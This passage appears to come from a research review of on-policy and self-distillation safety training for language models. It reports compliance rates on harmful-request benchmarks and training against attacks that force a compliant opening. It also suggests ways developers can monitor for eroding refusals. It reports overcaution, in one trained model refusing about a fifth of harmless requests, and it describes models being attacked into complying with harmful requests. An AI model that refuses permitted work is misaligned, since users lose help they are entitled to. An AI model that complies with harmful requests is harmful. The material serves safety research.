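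On-policy training cut Qwen3-1.7B's compliance on HarmBench from 63.0% to 0.25%, while its average reasoning score rose slightly, from 71.4 to 72.0. ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' method of fine-tuning on safe answers the model writes in advance, left compliance at 8.75% and lowered the reasoning score to 67.8. Across five models, on-policy training led to reasoning scores about three points higher than ThinkSafe did. However, it also made Qwen3-1.7B more cautious with harmless requests. The model refused 20.8% of one set of them, up from none before training.

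The researchers chose the refusal instruction by testing how often it turned the original model's unsafe answers into safe ones. The more often an instruction did this, the safer the student model was. They found that most of the useful correction was in about the first ten tokens. Their Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters resisted every attempt to force a compliant opening, but attackers who kept revising their requests still sometimes succeeded.

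*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) addresses such attacks during training. The teacher receives the plain harmful request, while the student receives the same request with an attack added. The student trains on its own answers, some of which begin by complying, so it can learn to stop complying and refuse later in the answer.

These experiments differ most clearly in the hint and in how quickly the teacher changes. All versions in the table used fresh text and continued training from the latest student.

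| Experiment | Hint | Teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues | Correct demonstration | Slow average of the student | New skills, little forgetting |
| Sick and colleagues | The model's own reasoning and answer | Slow average of the student | Better general knowledge scores |
| Kim, Luo and colleagues | Correct solution | Original model | Worse mathematical reasoning |
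| Fu, Yu and colleagues | Safety or helpfulness instruction | Original model | Stronger refusals |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Compliment or unrelated remark | Latest student | Weaker refusals |

A fixed teacher prevents changes from compounding, but it cannot pass on anything the student has since learned. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that training with a fixed teacher was stable but less effective, while using the latest student as the teacher made training diverge. As a compromise, they moved the teacher's weights 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's after each update, so the teacher reflected roughly the last 20 to 100 updates. The strongest runs in the misalignment experiment lasted only 80 to 120 updates, so a slowly updated teacher might have delayed the loss of refusals. Over a longer run, it would still take on the student's changes.

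### What a developer could monitor

The most useful check is to measure the compliance rate on a fixed set of harmful requests throughout training. Testing every few dozen updates would have revealed the largest changes in these experiments long before the end of the run. With 440 requests and a compliance rate of 31%, the typical sampling error is about two percentage points, so a modest rise would be visible. Scoring how harmful the answers are would show whether the model is giving real help, and testing it on harmless requests would show whether it has started to refuse too much.

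Developers could detect eroding refusals earlier by comparing the latest model's probabilities for common refusal openings with the original model's on each harmful request. In the example with doubling odds, only 3% of answers comply after five rounds, but the odds of compliance have already risen 32-fold. This check takes little compute because it does not require complete answers. But it can miss a reasoning model that begins cautiously and then reasons its way to complying, so it cannot replace the compliance test.

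Testing the hint once before training is not enough, since the harmless hints in this experiment passed that test. Developers should keep earlier checkpoints and repeat the comparison with and without the hint as the model changes. If refusals begin to weaken, they can go back to a safer checkpoint and continue with a fixed teacher, or change the hint.
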